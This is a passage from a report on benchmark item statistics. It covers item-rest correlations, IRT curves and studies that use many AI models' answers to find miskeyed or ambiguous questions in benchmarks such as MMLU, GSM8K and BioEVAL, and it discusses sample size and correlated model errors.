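| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Another 22 MMLU-Pro items are missing from the table because all 72 models got the same mark on them, which leaves r undefined. The team sees the large number of easy items as a sign that MMLU-Pro is quickly becoming saturated. The easy items in the table still discriminate well on average, probably because some models in the sample are much weaker than the rest. If a few models have very low totals, an item that only they get wrong can have a high r.

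At the other end, a quarter of the MMLU items have a p below 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Models must often have preferred a particular wrong answer on these items or failed to answer in a format that could be marked correct. These items have an average r of about zero, so strong models did no better on them than weak ones.

The team also drew curves for three MMLU items without fitting an IRT model. It sorted the 66 models into six equal groups by their scores on the other items and plotted the share in each group that got the item right. For item 496, with an r of 0.84, the share rose with overall performance. For items 55 and 374, whose r was near zero or negative, some models that did well on the rest of MMLU did worse on these items.

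The p values for MMLU and MMLU-Pro cannot be compared because different models produced them, and the later models, used for MMLU-Pro, were generally stronger. MMLU-Pro has 373 items with a p of 0.8 or above, compared with two in MMLU, even though its developers made it to be harder. In the ten-model example, the item's p is 0.6, but it would be 0.2 if only the five weakest models had taken it and 1.0 if only the five strongest had. To compare difficulty, researchers would have to give both sets of items to the same models or connect the two samples through items that both had answered, which Hambleton and Jones call anchor items.

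Discrimination is also hard to compare. The average r calculated from the table is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro, and the team sees the higher values as consistent with the MMLU-Pro developers' aim of reducing noise. But very hard items have less room to discriminate than easy or moderately hard ones, and MMLU had more items that were very hard for the models tested on it. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of p values as MMLU, its average r would be about 0.33, so more than half of the gap comes from the mix. MMLU-Pro still had the higher average in all five rows. The differences were statistically significant in three rows, but not in the 0.4 to 0.6 row or the last row, which has only two MMLU items. The remaining advantage may come from better items or from a newer sample with a wider range of ability.

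To test how much the results depended on the choice of models, the team expanded the MMLU-Pro sample to 122 models from 17 developers. It then recalculated the statistics on 1,000 random samples of 72 models, drawn with replacement. On average, the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for p and 0.97 for r. The team also recalculated the statistics leaving out each developer's models in turn, including 27 from Qwen and 21 from OpenAI. The correlations with the results for all 122 models averaged above 0.99.

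This is good evidence that the items keep roughly the same order when the sample changes moderately, but weaker evidence about any single item. The 90% interval for an item's r was 0.23 wide on average, so an item with an estimate of 0.20 could plausibly fall into the University of Washington's "poor" or "good" category. The high correlations are also less surprising because the sample was expanded from the original 72 models. The team acknowledges that the checks do not establish that the models are independent of each other.

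### Why a high r does not prove validity

The item-rest correlation is the correlation between scores on one item and total scores on the other items, so a fault that all the items share cannot lower it. Suppose ten models are equally good at mathematics and can each solve 80 of 100 items, but the marking program accepts only a letter as an answer. Five models always give a letter and score 80. The other five write out the answer in words half the time and score 40.

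On a typical item, four models in the first group and two in the second receive credit. This gives a p of 0.6 and an item-rest correlation of 0.39, which would count as good under the University of Washington guide. KR-20 for the whole test is 0.95. The benchmark is excellent by these statistics, but it does not separate the models by mathematical ability, and the whole 40-point gap between the groups is construct-irrelevant variance.

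Suppose the developers fix the marking on one item so that it accepts words as well as letters. Four models in each group now get that item right, and its r is zero. If the developers then removed the items with the lowest r, they would remove the only item that is marked fairly.

In the study by Balepur and colleagues, badly written items separated strong models from weak ones well, perhaps because the items tested an irrelevant skill, such as coping with unclear wording. An item's r can also be too high to be useful, because an item that agrees almost perfectly with the others adds little information. Linacre calls this the attenuation paradox.

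The University of Washington guide repeats a caution from Mehrens and Lehmann's 1973 textbook that item analysis shows internal consistency rather than validity, and that judging validity requires a criterion outside the test. Factor analysis can look for several abilities within the scores, but it also uses only the test's own items.

A low r is just as ambiguous. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists the objection that it may reflect varied test content rather than an invalid item. If 18 of the 20 mathematics items involve division and two involve geometry, the geometry items may have the lowest correlations because the rest of the test measures something else. Deleting them could well raise KR-20, but it would leave the benchmark with no geometry.

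## Using response patterns to find faulty questions

A low or negative item-rest correlation can help developers find items that may be faulty, though it doesn't identify the fault. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would need about 3,500 hours to check them all. If the models' marks single out a few hundred suspicious items, experts can read those first.

### The pattern a wrong key leaves

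Suppose 80 models answer the pen question, and the key wrongly lists 6 packs. Among the 40 weaker models, 16 guess 6 or round down, so they get the mark. Among the 40 stronger models, two answer 6, and the other 38 are marked wrong despite answering correctly. The success rate falls from 40% to 5% as ability rises, the reverse of the normal pattern.

Precision and coverage measure how well a search for such patterns works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really faulty, and coverage is the share of faulty items that the search flags. If 50 of 1,000 items are miskeyed and a search flags 40 of them along with 20 sound items, its precision is 67% and its coverage is 80%. A search can have high precision and still miss most of the errors. If it flagged only the most suspicious item, and that item was miskeyed, its precision would be 100% but its coverage would be 2%.

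### Why items should not be negatively correlated

Sang Truong, Yuheng Tu and colleagues at Stanford University give a mathematical basis for the search in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. A model's performance is commonly summarized by its total or average score. They assume that this score is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about ability in the model's marks. Under this assumption, if two models both score 17 out of 20, it makes no difference which 17 items each one solved.

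This assumption restricts how items can behave. Suppose two models have the same marks on every item except two. One model solves only the pen question, and the other solves only a geometry item. If the total contains all the information, neither pattern can be a sign of higher ability, so the ratio of their probabilities must be the same for weak and strong models. If success on one item does not affect success on another at a given ability, that ratio is

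(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are a model's chances of solving the pen question and the geometry item. Each half of the expression is the odds of success on one item. A weak model might have a 50% chance on the pen question and 20% on the geometry item, so its odds are four times as high on the pen question. A strong model with an 80% chance on the pen question must then have a 50% chance on the geometry item, because its odds also have to differ by a factor of four.

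The odds of solving each item therefore rise together. This gives the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which items differ in difficulty but all discriminate equally. An AI model that solves one item is more likely to be strong, and so more likely to solve any other. The correlation between two items, or between an item and the total score, can therefore be negative only by chance.

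The starting assumption is strong, because developers may report an average simply for convenience and real items do not all discriminate equally. But the conclusion holds under much weaker conditions than the Rasch model's. It is enough that a single ability underlies the answers and that more of it never lowers the chance of success. Truong and colleagues show that the conclusion also holds approximately for several abilities, provided that models good at one tend to be good at the others and that having more of any ability never makes an item harder.

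Chance can still produce a negative correlation for a sound item. With n independent models, the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n. If an item's true correlation is 0.20, the estimate falls below zero about 19% of the time with 20 models and about 4% with 80. A benchmark of 1,000 such items would produce about 190 false alarms with 20 models and about 40 with 80.

### Three signals and nine benchmarks

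The Stanford team calculated three signals for each item. The first is the item's correlation with the total score. The second is its average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which, like the biserial correlation, assumes a continuous scale behind the right and wrong answers. Suppose 30 of 80 models solve both of two items, 30 solve neither, ten solve only the first and ten solve only the second. The ordinary correlation is 0.50 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71. If a wrong key reverses the marks on one item, both correlations become negative but keep their size. The third signal, the scalability coefficient, compares the sum of an item's covariances with all the other items to what chance would produce.

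The team used existing results for nine sets of questions, each answered by 40 to 91 models. The sets included GSM8K, several parts of MMLU, the medical benchmark MedQA, the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and a set of Thai exams. For each set, the team ranked the questions by average tetrachoric correlation and had people with relevant knowledge check the 50 most suspicious. For example, two licensed medical professionals read the medical questions, and a native speaker read the Thai ones.

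The highest share of faulty items in any flagged set was 84% (42 of 50). The reviewers read only flagged items, so most of these benchmarks have no comparable figure for ordinary items. The reviewers also had reason to expect faults, as did the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro.

Many of the faults are hard to dispute. One Thai question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that converted the printed exam into text misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, so the correct option was missing. Some MMLU items lost their correct option when someone cut the options from five to four. An AIR-Bench item asks in slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who is a technology entrepreneur, to test whether a model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better than those that interpreted the word as slang for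 a woman.

### Two revisions of GSM8K

GSM8K provided a test of the method because Joshua Vendrow and colleagues had already revised the benchmark. They had people check the items on which models' answers varied, and released the revised version as GSM8K-Platinum. Of the 997 questions in the Stanford data, they had marked 88 as ambiguous or miskeyed. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before this revision and second from the top after it. Most models already scored so highly on GSM8K that a few faulty items could determine their ranking.

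Fifty questions drawn at random would contain four or five of the 88 known faults. All three signals found the faults faster than ranking questions by how much the models disagreed, but each found many early and then few more. Flagging only the questions that all three signals marked gave better results at first, but found fewer faults in the end than flagging every question that at least one signal marked.

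Vendrow's list was also incomplete. A psychologist who specializes in mathematics assessment read the items the signals had flagged and found 16 faulty ones that the list had missed. Some items counted as false alarms against the list were therefore probably real faults. The list also left out grading errors, which the Stanford team included. For example, one question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

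Grading errors were very common. The team had OpenAI's model o1 examine the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer key and examples of models' answers, and people then checked its verdicts. About 30 questions were faulty. About 28 of these had grading errors, one was ambiguous and one was miskeyed. The team reports that o1 identified faulty items with 98% precision. With only about 30 faulty items, even one false alarm would limit precision to 97%, so 98% is probably the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

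The team repeated the GSM8K analysis with smaller samples to find out how many models the method needs. Precision among the top 50 items rose as the team added more models, more developers, larger models and newer models. The team recommends using 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organizations, and repeating the analysis every quarter as developers release more. This advice is based on one benchmark, and the team's data for the Thai exams and AIR-Bench came from only about 40 models each.

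### A curve with an upper limit

Correlations summarize the whole pattern of marks in one number. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead examine how success changes with ability. They use the four-parameter curve

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here a, b and c are the discrimination, difficulty and guessing floor from the three-parameter model. The new parameter, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model will match the key. The table shows what the curve predicts for three items with four options each when a is 1 and c is 0.25.

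| Item | d | Three units below b | At b | Three units above b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 29% | 63% | 96% |
| Two equally good answers, one in the key | 0.5 | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Wrong key | 0 | 24% | 13% | 1% |

A low d means that even the strongest models rarely give the listed answer. The key may be wrong, the item may have no single best answer, or the item may be too hard for every model in the sample. In the last case, the key is correct and a stronger model might match it.

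Ranking items by their estimated d does not work well. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a d above 0.999, so the estimates could not rank most items. The fitting software can also converge on a poor solution. It gave one miskeyed item a d of 0.73, even though the success rate on that item fell as ability rose.

Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They measure fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the marks the models received, averaged over the models. They then subtract the value for d = 1 from the value for d = 0. A positive difference means that the curve with d = 0 fits better, which is a reason to suspect the key.

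For the miskeyed pen question, a curve with d at 0 can fall from 40% for the weaker models to 5% for the stronger ones, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.44. With d at 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is flat at 22.5%, the overall success rate, and the average log-likelihood is −0.53. The difference is about 0.10 per model, so over 80 models the marks are about 2,400 times as likely under the falling curve as under the flat one.

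The comparison requires an estimate of each model's ability. Faulty items could distort that estimate, so Land and Bikel first estimate ability using only the 16,300 items with an item-rest correlation above 0.20. They then hold those estimates fixed while fitting all the items.

### How well the comparison performs

Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, tested the method with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain factual questions. These are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH (competition problems). In the other four, a model must pick the best of two or more responses to a request. Developers use these four to test models that judge other models' output. The table shows the precision of several ways of ranking items.

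| How items are ranked | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of d = 0 and d = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| How often the ten strongest models reject the key | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low item-rest correlation | 98% | 88% |
| Low estimate of d | 95% | 87% |
| How often all models reject the key | 80% | 73.5% |

The item-rest correlation does as well as the new method among the top 100 items but worse further down the list. In the top 200, the difference between 95% and 88% is 14 items. A team that can check only a few dozen items may therefore gain nothing from the more complicated method.

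Most of the reference labels behind these figures came from an AI judge, GPT-5.4. It read each item with arguments from models that accepted the key and models that rejected it, then classified the key as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. The precision figures leave out items in the last group. Because GPT-5.4 is a strong model, it may make the same mistakes as other strong models. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, which shows that the ranking did not depend much on its own answers, but does not show that its labels were correct.

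Land and Bikel could not judge the GPQA questions without expert knowledge, so they assumed that every answer key was correct. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA items, and all six therefore count as false alarms. If about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, as Epoch AI estimates, some of the six may actually be faulty.

The 95% may apply less well to ordinary capability benchmarks. The method flagged 874 items across all seven benchmarks, but only 32 came from the three factual benchmarks, which supplied 30% of all items tested. The result therefore mainly concerns tests of which response is better, where developers often assign labels by a mechanical rule. For example, one answer labeled as better in this way, on Japanese business etiquette, says women should take the lead in meetings.

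The method needs fewer models than Land and Bikel's 114. With 57 models, precision in the top 100 was still 97%. It fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. These figures are reasonably consistent with the Stanford team's advice to use 60 to 80 models.

### Items that every model misses

If every model fails an item, the item cannot correlate with anything, and a curve fitted to it gives no information about ability. Land and Bikel had to leave out 27 such items and read them by hand. Developers can check whether the models all chose the same wrong answer on these items.

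Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used response patterns to find faulty MMLU questions in a preprint dated December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key listed another. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. They could not settle the other six, so between 91% and 100% of the 69 disputed keys were wrong.

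One question asks what happens to American net exports and output when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed "both fall" as correct. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and output stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the last, the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. Automatically replacing the key with the models' answer would therefore have introduced two new errors.

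Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items. The models agreed on an answer other than the key for 134 of the 1,500 questions, but the paper calls these questions only candidates for review because models can share errors.

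Results from other subjects also show that the reason for a failure matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly in a set of statistics exams. Two had wrong answer keys. The rest were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), some of the hardest questions asked about a document that the prompt did not include, which is a fault in the item. Others asked about court rulings that came after the models' training. Those questions may be sound, since a lawyer would need to know the rulings.

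Comparing versions of the same item can help locate a fault. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports that 12 models all scored zero on the Bengali version of one set of mathematics problems, although three exceeded 67% overall. The English text specifies that a man's dogs each have 13 puppies with spots, and the answer depends on that clause. The Bengali text was corrupt, and models that reasoned at length reached the answer supported by the corrupt text. An automated check missed the fault because the numbers were the same in every language.

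### Audits with easy items for comparison

A high rate of faults among suspicious questions means little if reviewers would find as many in other questions. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) therefore included a comparison group in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark from 22 research groups. After 21 models had answered its 380 multiple-choice questions, the team took the 20 hardest, which at most three models had solved, and 20 that every model had solved. They shuffled these together and sent them to experts who did not know which were which. Seventeen experts replied, casting 231 votes.

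| Recommendation | 20 hardest items | 20 easiest items |
|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |

The experts wanted changes to 80% of the hardest items and 25% of the easiest, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0012). They blamed many of the failures shared by nearly all the models on ambiguous wording, unclear phrases such as "least important", or a second defensible answer. This is some of the best evidence that extreme difficulty for models can point to faulty items, because the experts judged both groups of items without knowing how the models had done.

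The experts wanted to revise 25% of these items, even though the items had already passed expert review and every model had answered them correctly. Some of the revisions may have been minor. But if the same share of the 340 unaudited questions needed changes, there would be 85 more such questions, four times as many as the audit found.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a similar comparison for medical questions, with a language model as the auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each question and its answer key without seeing the 12 tested models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend every key that Claude had challenged. The challenge stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that all 12 had solved. The trend agrees with BioEVAL's, but an auditor that shares the tested models'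 knowledge will object more often where they fail, so clinicians would have to confirm the faults.

### Errors that models share with the key

Response patterns reveal an incorrect answer key only when strong models give a different answer. If the models make the same mistake as the question writer, or have memorized the benchmark's answers, the faulty question looks sound.

Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the keys that the method had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have memorized the benchmark's labels during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. The marks alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If most of the models had behaved this way, the method would have flagged far fewer of the wrong keys.

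Yue and Vance's study can be used to estimate coverage, because experts had already corrected 85 of the keys in its sample for MMLU-Redux. The 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of these, so the method's coverage was 40%, although every dispute it settled was a real error. If it also caught 40% of the errors that nobody had found before, its 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 wrong keys in the sample. The two searches together found 114, which would leave about 44 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since errors that are obvious to experts are likely to be obvious to models too.

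Land and Bikel's results suggest that their method also misses many faults. The AI judge classified 81% of the 874 flagged items (about 710) as either mislabeled or a matter of taste, along with 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items (about 550). The method therefore found a little over half of the items that the judge classified as questionable.

Developers can increase coverage by flagging more items, but this lowers precision. For example, they could flag an item when at least 10 of 12 models give an answer other than the key, instead of only when all 12 do. Experts would then have to read more sound items for each fault they find.

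### Sound items that look faulty

A sound item can produce the same response pattern as a miskeyed one. Suppose a developer changes one detail in a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. Strong models recognize the riddle and give the usual answer, while weak models do not know it and guess, so a quarter of them are right. The success rate falls as ability rises, even though the key is correct and the item has exposed a real weakness in the strong models. Land and Bikel suspect that something similar happened with the flagged GPQA items, whose wrong options were meant to look plausible.

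An item may also test a second skill that the strongest models lack. For example, a general knowledge test might include a few questions about Thai customs. Small models trained mainly on Thai text might answer these correctly but do badly on everything else, while larger models might do the reverse. The Thai questions would then correlate negatively with the total score. The proof that correlations cannot be negative does not cover this case, because models good at one ability are bad at the other.

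The hard chat items in RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study, are more difficult to classify. Each item pairs a short, accurate response with a longer one that contains deliberately added errors, and the key marks the short response as better. The method flagged 32% of these items. Land and Bikel argue that extreme brevity can be a worse fault than the added error. But the models may be biased toward long answers, which such a benchmark ought to detect. An AI judge with the same bias would agree with the models, so people need to decide what the items should reward before they call the keys wrong.

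If developers delete flagged items without reading them, they remove questions just because strong models disagree with the key. The remaining items reward agreement with those models, and scores rise even if the models have not improved. BioEVAL's audit suggests how large this effect can be. The team withheld 21 questions, 16 of them from the hardest group, and the best model scored 90% on the remaining 359. If it had solved two of the 16 hard questions and all five easy ones, its score on all 380 would have been about 87%. The three-point rise is justified if the questions were faulty, but deleting 16 sound hard questions would have raised the score just as much.

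Benchmark developers should therefore use statistics only to choose which items experts read first. Land and Bikel say the same of their own method. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three disputed GPQA items. One had a key that independent evidence suggested was wrong, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Nobody could have distinguished these faults from the marks alone. In BioEVAL, the experts recommended removing only two of the 21 withheld questions, and the team plans to return the other 19 once the question writers have revised them.

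## What item statistics mean when the test takers are AI models

Rough statistics are enough to search for faulty items, because experts read the flagged items. Developers need stronger statistical evidence to describe an item as hard, or as good at separating strong models from weak ones. Such descriptions apply to a particular population of test takers, which is usually clear in school testing. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) describes how TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, tested eighth-graders in 56 regions in 2011. TIMSS typically drew a random sample of about 150 schools and 4,000 students in each region, so an item's p estimates the success rate among all eighth-graders there.

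There is no complete list of AI models from which to draw a sample. Benchmark developers use the models they can afford to run or those with published results. What counts as one model is also unclear, because companies release several sizes of the same model and outsiders modify them. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) combine MMLU results for 6,544 entries on two public leaderboards, but warn that this is not the number of independently developed model families. If 60% of the tested models answer an item correctly (p = 0.60), that figure therefore describes those models exactly but is an uncertain estimate for any wider group.

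### How much a sample of 12 or 80 models can show

Even a random sample of models would describe an item imprecisely if it were small. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation is to transform r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent test takers. An r of 0.30 gives a z of 0.31. With 12 models the standard error is 1/3, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.34 to 0.96, and converting back gives an r between −0.33 and 0.75.

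| Independent models | 95% interval when r is 0.30 | 95% interval when p is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.33 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 192 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 320 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With 12 models, an item with an r of 0.30 could be excellent or miskeyed. The Stanford team recommends 60 to 80 models for finding faulty items, which is enough to detect a strongly negative r but not to distinguish a fair item from a good one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a larger sample, with answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

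Running the same models again reduces the chance variation in each model's scores but does not add test takers. Ten runs of 12 models fill 120 rows of a response matrix, but the sample is still 12 models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination fell in proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. The error in a model's estimated ability fell in the same way with the number of items. A benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen models can therefore give good estimates of the models' abilities but poor estimates of item difficulty and discrimination.

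Developers can get more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the right option instead of marking its answer 1 or 0. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with ordinary marks improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with ordinary marks. But the simulations assumed that both kinds of response have the same average, and in the real MMLU data the average probability of the right option was systematically lower than the accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and chooses it gets a full mark. Some companies also don't disclose these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no simple probability to record.

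### Why 80 models may count as fewer

The intervals above assume that models of known ability succeed or fail on an item independently of one another. But real models share training data, methods and ancestors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a second leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same basic design or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for these similarities.

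Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. In a response matrix, their two rows would contain little more information than one.

Leading models also tend to fail together. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies on 1,125 questions from research settings. For every pair of top models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, scores across the chemistry and physics settings correlated above 0.8. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.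 A majority vote of the 15 models in that study scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

People would also show some of this agreement because they fall for the same tempting options. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

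*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why repeated runs do not help. The study collected rough estimates of quantities from 15 models. One model's repeated answers to an item varied almost independently around their average, but the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 when extreme items had less weight. Repeating runs therefore averages out the variation within a model but not the error that models share. Removing items with suspect answer keys changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not the main cause of the shared error.

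Survey statisticians have a formula for samples made up of related members. If n models come from families of m models each, and the marks of two family members on an item have a correlation of ρ beyond what their abilities explain, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 80 models come from ten families of eight and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 80 / 4.5, or about 18. The formula is exact for averages such as p but only approximate for correlations. With 18 models, the interval for an r of 0.30 would run from about −0.20 to 0.67. If the models in each family were identical, the effective sample size would be ten.

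The value of 0.5 is invented, and the agreement rates above cannot replace it because they include mistakes that almost any test taker would make on the same item. However, some direct evidence suggests that model families have their own patterns. On MMLU's high school government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average probabilities of a right answer could differ in estimated ability. The models formed separate bands on a chart, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral's. The models in that band apparently did well on different items from the other models.

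Benchmark developers can test how much one model family affects item statistics by leaving it out and recalculating. OpenEval's item statistics hardly changed when its team left out each developer's models in turn. This suggests that no single developer's models have much effect on the statistics, but the test cannot detect tendencies that all the developers' models share. Those tendencies affect how difficult an item appears, and a model trained in a new way may not have them.

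### Items that stop separating models

An item's statistics also change when the models improve. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and counted how many of the 66 pairs of models each item separated. An item that k models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) pairs.

| Models that answered correctly | Items | Pairs that each item separates |
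|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 |

The 148 items in the first row, over a third of the benchmark, made no difference to the ranking because all 12 models solved 143 of them and none solved the other five. The 134 items in the last row are 33% of the benchmark but account for 68.9% of all the separations. A lead of a few points between two models therefore depends on far fewer than the benchmark's 406 items.

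The count shows only how many pairs of models an item separates, whether the item favors the stronger or the weaker model in each pair. The count also depends on how answers are marked. Pall's program compared each answer with a reference text and rejected some correct answers that were in a different form. When a language model judged the answers to most of the questions instead, the new ranking of the 12 models was not positively related to the original. Some items may therefore separate models by how they write their answers.

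The same calculation shows what happens to sound items over time. The table gives invented results for two items from the mathematics benchmark and three generations of 12 models.

| Item | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen question | 6 right, 36 pairs | 11 right, 11 pairs | 12 right, 0 pairs |
| Hard geometry item | 0 right, 0 pairs | 3 right, 27 pairs | 9 right, 27 pairs |

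The items themselves have not changed. A developer who kept only the items that separated the first generation would have kept the pen question and deleted the geometry item, but only the geometry item separates the third generation. MMLU's high school mathematics questions may show something like the first stage. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 items, and the median difficulty of the rest was more than two standard deviations above the average model's ability. Most of their data came from an archived leaderboard, and many of these items might discriminate well among stronger models.

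Mixing model generations in one sample can hide saturation. Suppose 40 old models average 40% on a benchmark and 40 new ones average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. An item that 10% of the old models and 90% of the new ones solve correlates at 0.78 with the benchmark score, even if it is uncorrelated with the score within each generation. Despite this high correlation, the item doesn't help someone choose between two new models.

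Item response theory puts item difficulty and model ability on the same scale, so it can give some warning that a benchmark may soon saturate. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared collection of evaluation results, compared item difficulty with model ability and suggested that GPQA might quickly go from hard to saturated. For the best models, it was already largely saturated.

### Scoring models on items calibrated with students

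Researchers can avoid relying on small, changing samples of models by calculating the item statistics from people's answers. Fang and colleagues did this with PATCH, a method they first presented in 2024. They took 88 mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, along with the difficulty and discrimination that TIMSS had estimated from students' answers. Four models answered the items under 11 slightly different versions of the instructions. The team marked the answers by hand using the official rules and calculated each model's ability on the students' scale. This method works even with a single model, because the item statistics come from the students' answers.

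GPT-4 with Vision came first, ahead of the average for every region. Its lead over South Korea was statistically significant when measured by the percentage of correct answers (p < 0.01) but not on the item response theory scale (p = 0.24), and the team concluded that the model was not superhuman. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a non-significant difference does not show that the model and the Korean students were equal. The models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that whether a model appears to beat people can depend on the scoring method.

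PATCH assumes that items work the same way for models as for students. In the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts for more on an item that discriminates well, so two test takers with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates. PATCH therefore gives the most weight to the items that best separated students, which may not be the ones that best separate models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether tests validated only on people are valid for models, but they consider them better than unvalidated benchmarks.

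### Do the same items challenge people and models?

An item's difficulty for people only moderately predicts its difficulty for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared models' accuracy on competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings on a scale designed for human competitors, and found a correlation of −0.52. Models were generally less accurate on problems rated harder, but there were many exceptions. On questions from two American medical exams, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.39 between measures of models' responses and difficulty for human candidates.

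How closely item difficulty for models matches item difficulty for people also depends on the school subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models gave to the right answer with people's success rates. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.56 on intermediate reading items, but some were negative for fourth-grade history, meaning that those models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on items that children found harder.

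Even when the order of difficulty is similar, the difficulty values can be wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam. It explains that models that are too similar in ability cannot give reliable estimates, particularly for easy items that nearly all of them solve.

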